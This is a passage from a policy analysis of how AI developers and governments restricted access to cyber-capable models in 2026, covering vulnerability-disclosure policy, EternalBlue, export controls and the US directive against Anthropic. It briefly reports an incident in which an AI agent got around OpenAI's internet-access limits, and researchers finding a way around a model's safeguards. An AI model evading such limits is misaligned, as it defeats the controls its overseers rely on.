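OpenAI, however, took safety measures in the second half of 2026 despite competitive pressure. In August it was adding monitoring that required about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The pause followed a series of security incidents, including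 one in which an AI agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. A company may well react faster to its own accidents than to harm its customers might do to strangers, because it suffers more of the harm from its own accidents.

### Selling scarcity

AI companies can also make money from restricted access. ABI Research reports that Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up their free credits. Axios observed in June that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from frightening hacking abilities while keeping them away from bad actors, at a time when both companies were considering going public.

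This income makes it easier for the developer to afford restricting access, which is good if the restriction is justified. But a security company might pay more for a model if its competitors cannot get it. The developer would then have a reason to keep the restriction even after the safety case for it no longer held.

Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" because they help choose which security companies prosper. Suppose two firms sell code audits of similar quality, and only one gets Mythos. Its audits then find more exploitable flaws, and customers move to it, although the skills of both firms' staff are unchanged. ABI Research similarly complains that a small programme entrenches the large software and security companies that were already ahead, but it accepts that starting with them is a practical way to deal with the flaws that could do the most damage.

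Developers have partly answered the charge by opening applications and publishing more of their criteria. Competition also helps, because a firm that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI or Google. But the charge has also become stronger, because Anthropic now runs its own code-scanning product on Mythos and decides which makers of similar products may use the model. Google has the same conflict of interest with CodeMender. This is a problem even if both companies act fairly, because a rejected competitor has no good way to tell whether they did.

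In June, Axios left open whether companies with access would build products that companies without it could not match. Answering this would require data on contracts and lost customers, which security firms seldom publish. Access probably gives companies less of an advantage in finding flaws, where older models already do well, than in proving that those flaws are dangerous.

Some critics say the warnings about Mythos were marketing. They note that Anthropic's reported valuation rose from $380 billion in February to as much as $800 billion after the announcement, that the company had recently lost its US government contract, and that it launched Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after revealing Mythos. ABI Research replies that Project Glasswing could serve Anthropic's public relations and still carry a warning defenders should take seriously.

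That reply seems right. Investors would also pay more for a company whose warnings were true, so the valuation is weak evidence about whether Anthropic exaggerated. Better evidence comes from outside the company, and it supports a real improvement, though a smaller one than some early headlines implied. Mozilla, for example, said two weeks after the limited release that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The commercial motive is still a good reason to want independent tests before believing a developer that calls its product too dangerous to sell.

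### Agreements between rivals

If rivals agree to wait, T becomes longer. In the example, a company that counts all the harm and expects a rival to release in two months gets a value of 12 from withholding. If an agreement delays the rival's release to six months, the value rises to 36.

Whether the agreement holds depends on how much of the harm each company counts. If two companies with equally capable models both count all of it, each wants to wait as long as the other does, and they mainly need a way to check on each other. If both count only 30%, each would rather sell even while the other waits, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. Waiting could still be worthwhile overall, because it would prevent 10 a month in harm and cost the companies 8 in revenue.

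Developers discussed agreements of this kind in autumn 2026, but about the pace of AI development in general rather than access to cyber capabilities specifically. Siddiqui writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

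One difficulty with industry-wide limits is choosing what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the improvement from letting a model reason at length, 凤凰网 reported. Perplexity would be a particularly poor guide to hacking skill, which also depends on the software around the model and how long the model is allowed to run.

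On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The essay also defends competition, which they say drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. An agreement among the largest sellers about when to sell would reduce some of these benefits, and customers might reasonably ask whether it was a safety measure or a cartel.

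An agreement to wait would also bind only the developers who joined it. American developers could agree to wait for a year, but open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones on cyber tests after about half a year. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, has used Chinese progress to argue against regulation. When Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks in July, Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking, so American developers had more room to restrict cyber capabilities at that point than those benchmarks implied.

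### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to do what voluntary agreements cannot. It would be built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Anthropic says it has started to follow some of these voluntarily. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the company already works with embedded evaluators and is running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

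These principles would affect competition over access indirectly, because they do not decide who may use a cyber-capable model. A company that must finish the same tests as its rivals before releasing a model loses fewer customers by waiting for the results. OpenAI asked in October for a similar combination of collective action by developers and government measures that change developers' incentives. Making developers liable for harm would change a different part of the formula by raising the share of harm that a company takes into account.

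Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a leading company, but Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The recruiting story is plausible, though it comes from the person whose strategy it supports, and it applies more easily to practices that employees admire than to ones that drive customers away.

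Karpf (2026), responding to an earlier essay by Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the company winning the race write the rules, especially as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. That is a little too sweeping, because Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, and OpenAI called for shared standards within hours of the November one, although its call was vaguer and did not mention government involvement.

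Sacks has made a harsher accusation, "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025, before the November proposals, he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing such a strategy through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* directed the accusation back at Sacks, noting that he had made much of his own fortune by investing in technology companies.

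The argument over whether regulation restrains large AI companies or protects them resumed in August 2026. Amodei replied that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's scaling policy likewise says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

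Both sides have money at stake, so it is more useful to judge a rule by who would bear its costs than by either side's motives. A fixed-price testing requirement is a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up, unless the law exempts small developers. A limit on the pace of development that applies only to the most advanced companies gives the others time to catch up. Suspicion of regulatory capture would be most justified if a law required safeguards that users cannot remove. Open-weight models could not comply, so Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors, whether or not the rule also kept exploits away from criminals.

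## Why a state may keep a cyber capability for itself

Companies lose sales when they hold back a model, but a state can gain from keeping secret the flaws a model finds, because governments also break into computers. Suppose an intelligence agency discovers the missing length check in the clinic's program, and a foreign weapons laboratory runs the same program. If the agency tells the maker, both the clinic and the laboratory can install a patch. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the laboratory's files, but the clinic stays vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

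A restricted model creates the same conflict on a larger scale. Every defender who gets the model may fix a flaw that the state's spies were using or would soon have found. But the state also has reason to share the model widely, because it has its own hospitals and ministries to protect.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" means the interests at stake). The government created it in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. The intelligence agencies denied this and revealed the process to support their denial. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023,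 Per First-Ever Report* adds that the agencies largely failed to follow the process in its first three years.

It works as follows:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies on the review board. They include the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and Energy.
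3. Those agencies have five days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their own work.
4. If they disagree, the finder can bring in experts to argue its case, and the board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the finder has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

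The board also has options in between. It can warn only selected organisations, or limit how the government may use the flaw.

Under the 2017 charter, the board should favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Its members weigh four sets of interests: defence; intelligence and police operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. An annex lists more concrete questions, including how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, whether people will install a patch if the maker issues one, and whether the agency could get the same intelligence some other way.

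These are sensible questions, but the answers are often guesses. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge such risks, because they don't know how many medical devices or cash machines contain their code.

The process has several gaps. The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The NSA, which has a strong interest in keeping flaws, runs the secretariat, and TechTarget reported that some people saw this as a conflict of interest. Most of the process is set by policy rather than law, and Jason Healey, a former strategist at the US cyber defence agency, told Zero Day he could easily imagine an administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it.

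The published figures reveal little about how the board decides. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. Ten of them came from earlier years, so the board had previously voted to keep them. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched. Officials have long said that the board discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that rate held for new flaws in fiscal 2023, the board disclosed 29 and kept about three, not counting flaws exempt from review.

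AI models could find more flaws than this kind of procedure can handle. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If an agency found even a tenth as many, a board that consults a dozen departments about each one would have to review them in batches or let the agency decide. The procedure also applies only to individual flaws and does not determine who should get a tool that can find thousands of them.

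### How long a flaw stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses rare data on this question from a private group of exploit developers, whose records cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016.

On average, a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. The researchers also estimated the collision rate, the share of a stock of flaws that outsiders find and disclose within a given period. It was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years.

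Ablon and Bogart saw two possible explanations for the low yearly rate at which others find the same flaw. Flaws may be so plentiful that others usually find different ones, in which case reporting one protects people only modestly. Or flaws may be so hard to find that a secret one is fairly likely to stay secret. Both explanations give some support to keeping flaws secret. But the rate is not zero, and the harm could be severe if a hostile state found even one of the same flaws.

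Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public. Critics, however, mainly worry about adversaries who find a flaw and keep it secret too, and no public dataset would record those discoveries.

### When models make rediscovery fast

Suppose other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that someone else has found it after t years is then 1 − e^(−λt). RAND's yearly figure implies λ is about 0.059. In the second row below, λ is ten times as high, an illustrative assumption about how much AI models speed up rediscovery.

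| Rate of rediscovery | Found within 90 days | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's yearly rate | 1.4% | 5.7% | 16% |
| Ten times faster | 13% | 44% | 83% |

(RAND's measured figure for 90 days was somewhat lower, so the real rate was not quite constant.)

The faster rate favours disclosure. It makes a flaw the agency keeps secret less useful to the agency, since the flaw will probably not last three years, and more dangerous to everybody else, since an adversary is more likely to have it already.

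AI models may make collisions, in which separate groups find the same flaw, more common. Ablon and Bogart suggested that collisions were rare partly because private exploit developers and public researchers used different techniques and so found different flaws. If both groups now give similar models the same source code and a similar prompt, they will tend to look in the same places. According to Aspen Digital, a researcher has already used the open-weight Kimi K3 to discover new flaws in real software.

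But faster discovery also makes a flaw easier to replace. An agency that can find another way into the same system next week loses little when one flaw becomes public, and it may decide to use each flaw quickly before it is patched. So a government could disclose a larger share of the flaws it finds and still have more available at any moment than before.

The value of disclosing flaws depends heavily on whether the supply of them runs down. mtslive argues in *Cybersecurity after Mythos* that it does, because advanced models found several hundred flaws in Firefox but only one old flaw in some of the most heavily tested software. One would expect this pattern if each further flaw were harder to find. If so, disclosure permanently improves a program, which weakens the RAND argument that there is always another flaw. This seems plausible for programs that change slowly, but programs that gain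 new code every week also gain new flaws.

An intelligence agency has the greatest advantage while its model is better than anyone else's, because only it can then find the hardest flaws. This gives the agency a reason to want the model restricted, apart from keeping it from criminals. Defenders with the same model would undermine that advantage about as much as a rival spy agency would.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as AI vulnerability discovery advances in the United States and China. Her abstract, in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for a coordinated national and international effort to fix flaws. That effort would require intelligence services to disclose more of the flaws they find and to trust one another to do the same.

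### EternalBlue

A state can also lose a secret to a thief. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. After somebody obtained a collection of the NSA's tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

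On 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. It reached some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, forcing them to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, and they attributed it to Russia's military. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies such as the shipping company Maersk, and a former White House official put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The affected hospitals and companies had no part in the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret and received none of the intelligence gained from it.

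CIO Dive reported that criticism of the equities process grew after the NSA's prior knowledge of the Windows flaw became public. Dark Reading (2017) describes the new charter of November 2017 as the administration's response to demands for openness, which had increased after the Shadow Brokers' leaks.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the government's position in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in full in *Document*. Joyce called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He argued that criminals and hostile states would continue to hunt for flaws, and that investigators need exploits to identify them. He also thought it unlikely that American disclosures would close the same holes that adversaries use, and knew of no country that disclosed everything it found. Agencies also lose capabilities when they disclose flaws.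 FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes the government's side as having "given up some really exquisite capabilities".

A patch existed two months before WannaCry, and NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it infected some computers that had the patch. Defenders of the NSA can also cite these facts, but if the agency had reported the flaw when it began using it, the hospitals would have had five years to install the patch, not two months. Joyce's point about different holes was reasonable in 2017, when RAND's low collision rate supported it, but it becomes weaker as models make collisions more common.

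The case is also relevant to restricted models. An agency that uses such a model to build exploits has to guard every exploit as well as the model's parameters, because a thief can use a stolen exploit without the model.

### Export limits on encryption

Governments have also tried to restrict security tools themselves. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long, so Netscape offered a strong edition of its browser to Americans and a weak one to everybody else. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can get through all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in under 20 minutes.

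The government lifted most of these limits in 2000, but many web servers continued to accept the weak "export-grade" ciphers for old customers. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which let an attacker on the same network trick a modern browser and server into falling back on an export-grade key. Rented computers could break that key within hours for about $100. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website. Logjam, a second attack published two months later, exploited another export-grade method. Limits meant to weaken foreigners' security were still making Americans less secure 15 years after the government lifted most of them.

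Offering the general public a weaker edition of an AI model is rather like Netscape's release of two browsers, but the lasting damage would come from unrepaired software. Developers can retire an old model from their own servers in a day, whereas nobody could recall the weak ciphers from millions of other people's machines. But if a foreign company without access to the stronger model ships a flawed program, American customers may run it for the next ten years.

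A government can also control a hosted model more easily than it could control encryption. Encryption is mathematics that anyone can copy, and activists got around the export rules by printing source code in books and mailing them abroad. A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, so a government can cut off foreign users overnight, as the American government did in June 2026. It loses this advantage once somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. The situation is then much the same as in the 1990s, when foreign firms could sell the strong encryption that American firms could not.

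### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The new entries covered systems for creating, delivering and controlling such software, and the technology for developing it.

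"Technology" in export law includes technical knowledge. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain an exploit to a colleague abroad, or even to the foreign company whose product had the flaw. A licence can take weeks, during which the flaw remains unfixed. The department withdrew the draft, and the US government renegotiated the text, with Moussouris as one of its technical advisers. In December 2017 the member countries exempted sharing technology for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents.

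This precedent is closer to the AI case than encryption is, because both attackers and defenders use exploits. When officials tried to define attackers' tools, their definitions also covered defenders' tools. Developers face the same problem when they write a classifier. The 2017 solution exempted certain purposes. This works tolerably for people because a court can later ask why somebody sent an exploit to another country, but a model has to respond before anybody knows the purpose.

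In one respect, a hosted model is easier to regulate than intrusion software, because its developer can monitor a customer's requests and cut off access at any time, while an exporter loses control of a program once the buyer has it. Export law doesn't fit hosted models well, since the customer receives only answers, not the model. The Wassenaar controls also depend on each member's willingness to enforce them, and China is not a member.

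### China's reporting rule and its open models

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report any flaw they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publishing details before a fix exists, and forbid giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. China's rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws that private companies find, while the US process mainly covers flaws that the government itself finds or obtains. If a patch takes 60 days and the maker reports on time, officials know about the flaw for at least 58 days before customers can fix it.

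Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours. A government can have defensive reasons to want this information. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the Chinese rule had probably contributed to a rise in the use of zero-days by hackers based in China. The timing is consistent with this, though outsiders cannot trace a particular attack to a particular report.

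The ministry appears to take the duty seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into much of the world's software, and reported it to the tool's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not also told the ministry promptly.

Chinese companies can now use AI models to search their own products for flaws much faster, which will probably increase the number of flaws that reach the ministry. The Chinese state can therefore benefit from cyber-capable models without keeping any of them to itself.

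So far, the public evidence shows Chinese developers releasing such models and does not show Beijing holding them back. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and then of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 looks more like a company's own security check than a state restriction. Aspen Digital notes that Alibaba previewed a very large model, Qwen3.8-Max, within days of Kimi K3's release, without publishing benchmarks or details of how it works. This secrecy is not evidence that the state had limited the model's release.

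These releases are a little surprising if Chinese intelligence depends on a stock of secret flaws, because anyone who downloads Kimi may be able to use it to find some of the same flaws. Perhaps officials care more about spreading Chinese models than about keeping the flaws secret, or the people who approve releases don't consult the people who manage the stock. China's agencies may also have stronger models that nobody outside them has seen.

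### What intelligence agencies do with restricted models

The best-documented use is defensive. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026) reports that the NSA got Mythos through Project Glasswing and was testing its internal networks with authorisation. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner relayed a remark by the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, 2026). This caused some alarm, but Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) cites a US official who said that the flaws were found in a red-team exercise, not in a breach by outsiders.

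The remark is worrying but hard to interpret. The public account is second-hand and omits the number of systems, the type of flaw and what access the testers started with. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so an outsider would first need a way in, which the authorised testers may already have had.

The evidence of offensive use is weaker. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* covers the same reporting more cautiously. It says the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for flaws, and later began to explore offensive operations, but that it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in a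 live operation.

The tests on Microsoft's systems could serve defense or offense. A flaw in the NSA's own network setup is of little use against anyone else, but a flaw in Windows can be used to break into computers all over the world. The agency can report a Windows flaw to Microsoft or keep it secret, and any flaw its staff find with Mythos should go before the equities board like any other. No published figures show how many of these flaws have gone to the board or what it decided.

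Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that China and Russia will fear American cyber operations built on models they cannot use for their own defence, and that this fear raises the stakes for Chinese companies trying to catch up. Other governments have to plan without knowing whether the NSA uses Mythos for attacks. Even if it doesn't, a government that knows the agency has the model, and that its own defenders don't, has reason enough to want an equivalent.

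## How the US government took a part in deciding access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the US government had no settled role in deciding who could use such a model. In June it tried to establish one in two ways. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to choose their early users together with federal agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Developers can decline the invitation, but the ban has probably made them feel less free to do so.

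### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA.

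By the same deadline, 1 August, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days instead of 30. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The change also matters to defenders, because open-weight models have been matching the best closed ones after about half a year. A 90-day wait could have used up half of the defenders' head start, and a 30-day wait can still use up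 a sixth. The loss is smaller if open-weight developers rely on distilling the released model, because a later release then delays them as well.

The order states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but think those companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners themselves.

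Trump also gave agencies tasks that could help poorly equipped defenders. CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches in order of priority. This would give a community bank outputs-only access, meaning it could receive the patches without applying for a model.

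But the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as A&O Shearman points out. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a hospital that the agencies leave out cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

### The directive and its withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote for Reuters that, according to Anthropic, the order came after Amazon researchers reported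 a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the capability shown in the report was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5.

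On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the ban, but nothing changed for Fable 5. A new letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. GovConWire reported that the Commerce Department did not say how many partners there were or how it had selected them.

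On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, DW reported. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas and colleagues.

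| Date in June 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anyone, with safeguards | Selected defenders |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some partners | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Anyone, with safeguards, from 1 July | Selected defenders |

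After the withdrawal, Anthropic had commitments to the government that it had not had on 11 June, and these covered models it had not yet built. The department had shut down Anthropic's products once and could threaten to do so again. No statute or published rule set out these arrangements.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, the day of the partial reversal. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners, told officials who the partners were, and promised a general release within weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public by August.

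Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a wider release but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and companies.

OpenAI's agreement to the request was legally voluntary, but it came two weeks after its main rival had reportedly refused a similar one and lost two products overnight. That gave OpenAI good commercial reasons to agree, whatever it thought of the security argument. The framework that the executive order called for did not exist yet, so there were no agreed rules on how long the preview could last or who could join it.

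The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some people wondered whether the government was singling the company out with the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about powerful cyber models in general, but it does not explain why Anthropic received a worldwide ban with penalties. If the official's account to Axios is right, the simplest explanation is Anthropic's refusal.

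### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence. It can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs one, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a wider rule. The letters take effect without public consultation, so the department can use them when it needs to act quickly.

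Lutnick's letter had a wider effect than a letter about a Chinese chip factory, which affects a few shipments. It also affected people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American chipmaker gives controlled design files to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, that counts as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign, but people on work or student visas do.

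A chipmaker can comply because it knows who its employees are, but Anthropic sells access over the internet, often through company accounts that many people share. If it had blocked every connection from abroad, a Brazilian technician on a work visa could still have used Fable 5 through an Ohio hospital's account, while an American on holiday in Rome could not have used it.

Verifying every user's nationality would have taken far longer than one evening. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million users were foreign, for example, a check that caught 99.9% of them would still miss 100,000, and each could count as an unlicensed export. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. The company therefore had to either violate the order or cut off access for everyone.

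The problem was smaller for Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. Anthropic could have asked each organisation to keep its foreign staff from using the model, but many security teams would have lost people they needed. The exemption of 26 June avoided this by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Officials were now sorting users by employer instead of nationality, much as the developers' own access programmes do.

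### Whether access to a model is an export

The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a question and get an answer, while the parameters and source code stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

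Earlier official advice also supports this objection. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided the customer receives no technology or source code. Industry has relied on them since. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think BIS lacks this power.

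Lutnick's legal grounds raised a separate difficulty. One of the provisions he cited concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. Mayer Brown considers that risk credible, given what the models can reportedly do. But there was no precedent for requiring every foreigner to have a licence, whatever their country or purpose, even for routine work such as tidying a spreadsheet with Fable 5.

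Lutnick also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This power is broader and fits a new AI model better, but it still applies only to exports, so it leaves open whether giving access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for widely disseminated software, which Anthropic might have used for Fable 5.

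On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether using a hosted model is an export.

The government has some reasonable legal arguments. A foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Access can therefore transfer some of the model's knowledge without transferring any files. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from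 it. This seems a good reply to the distillation argument, as long as the rule stays the same.

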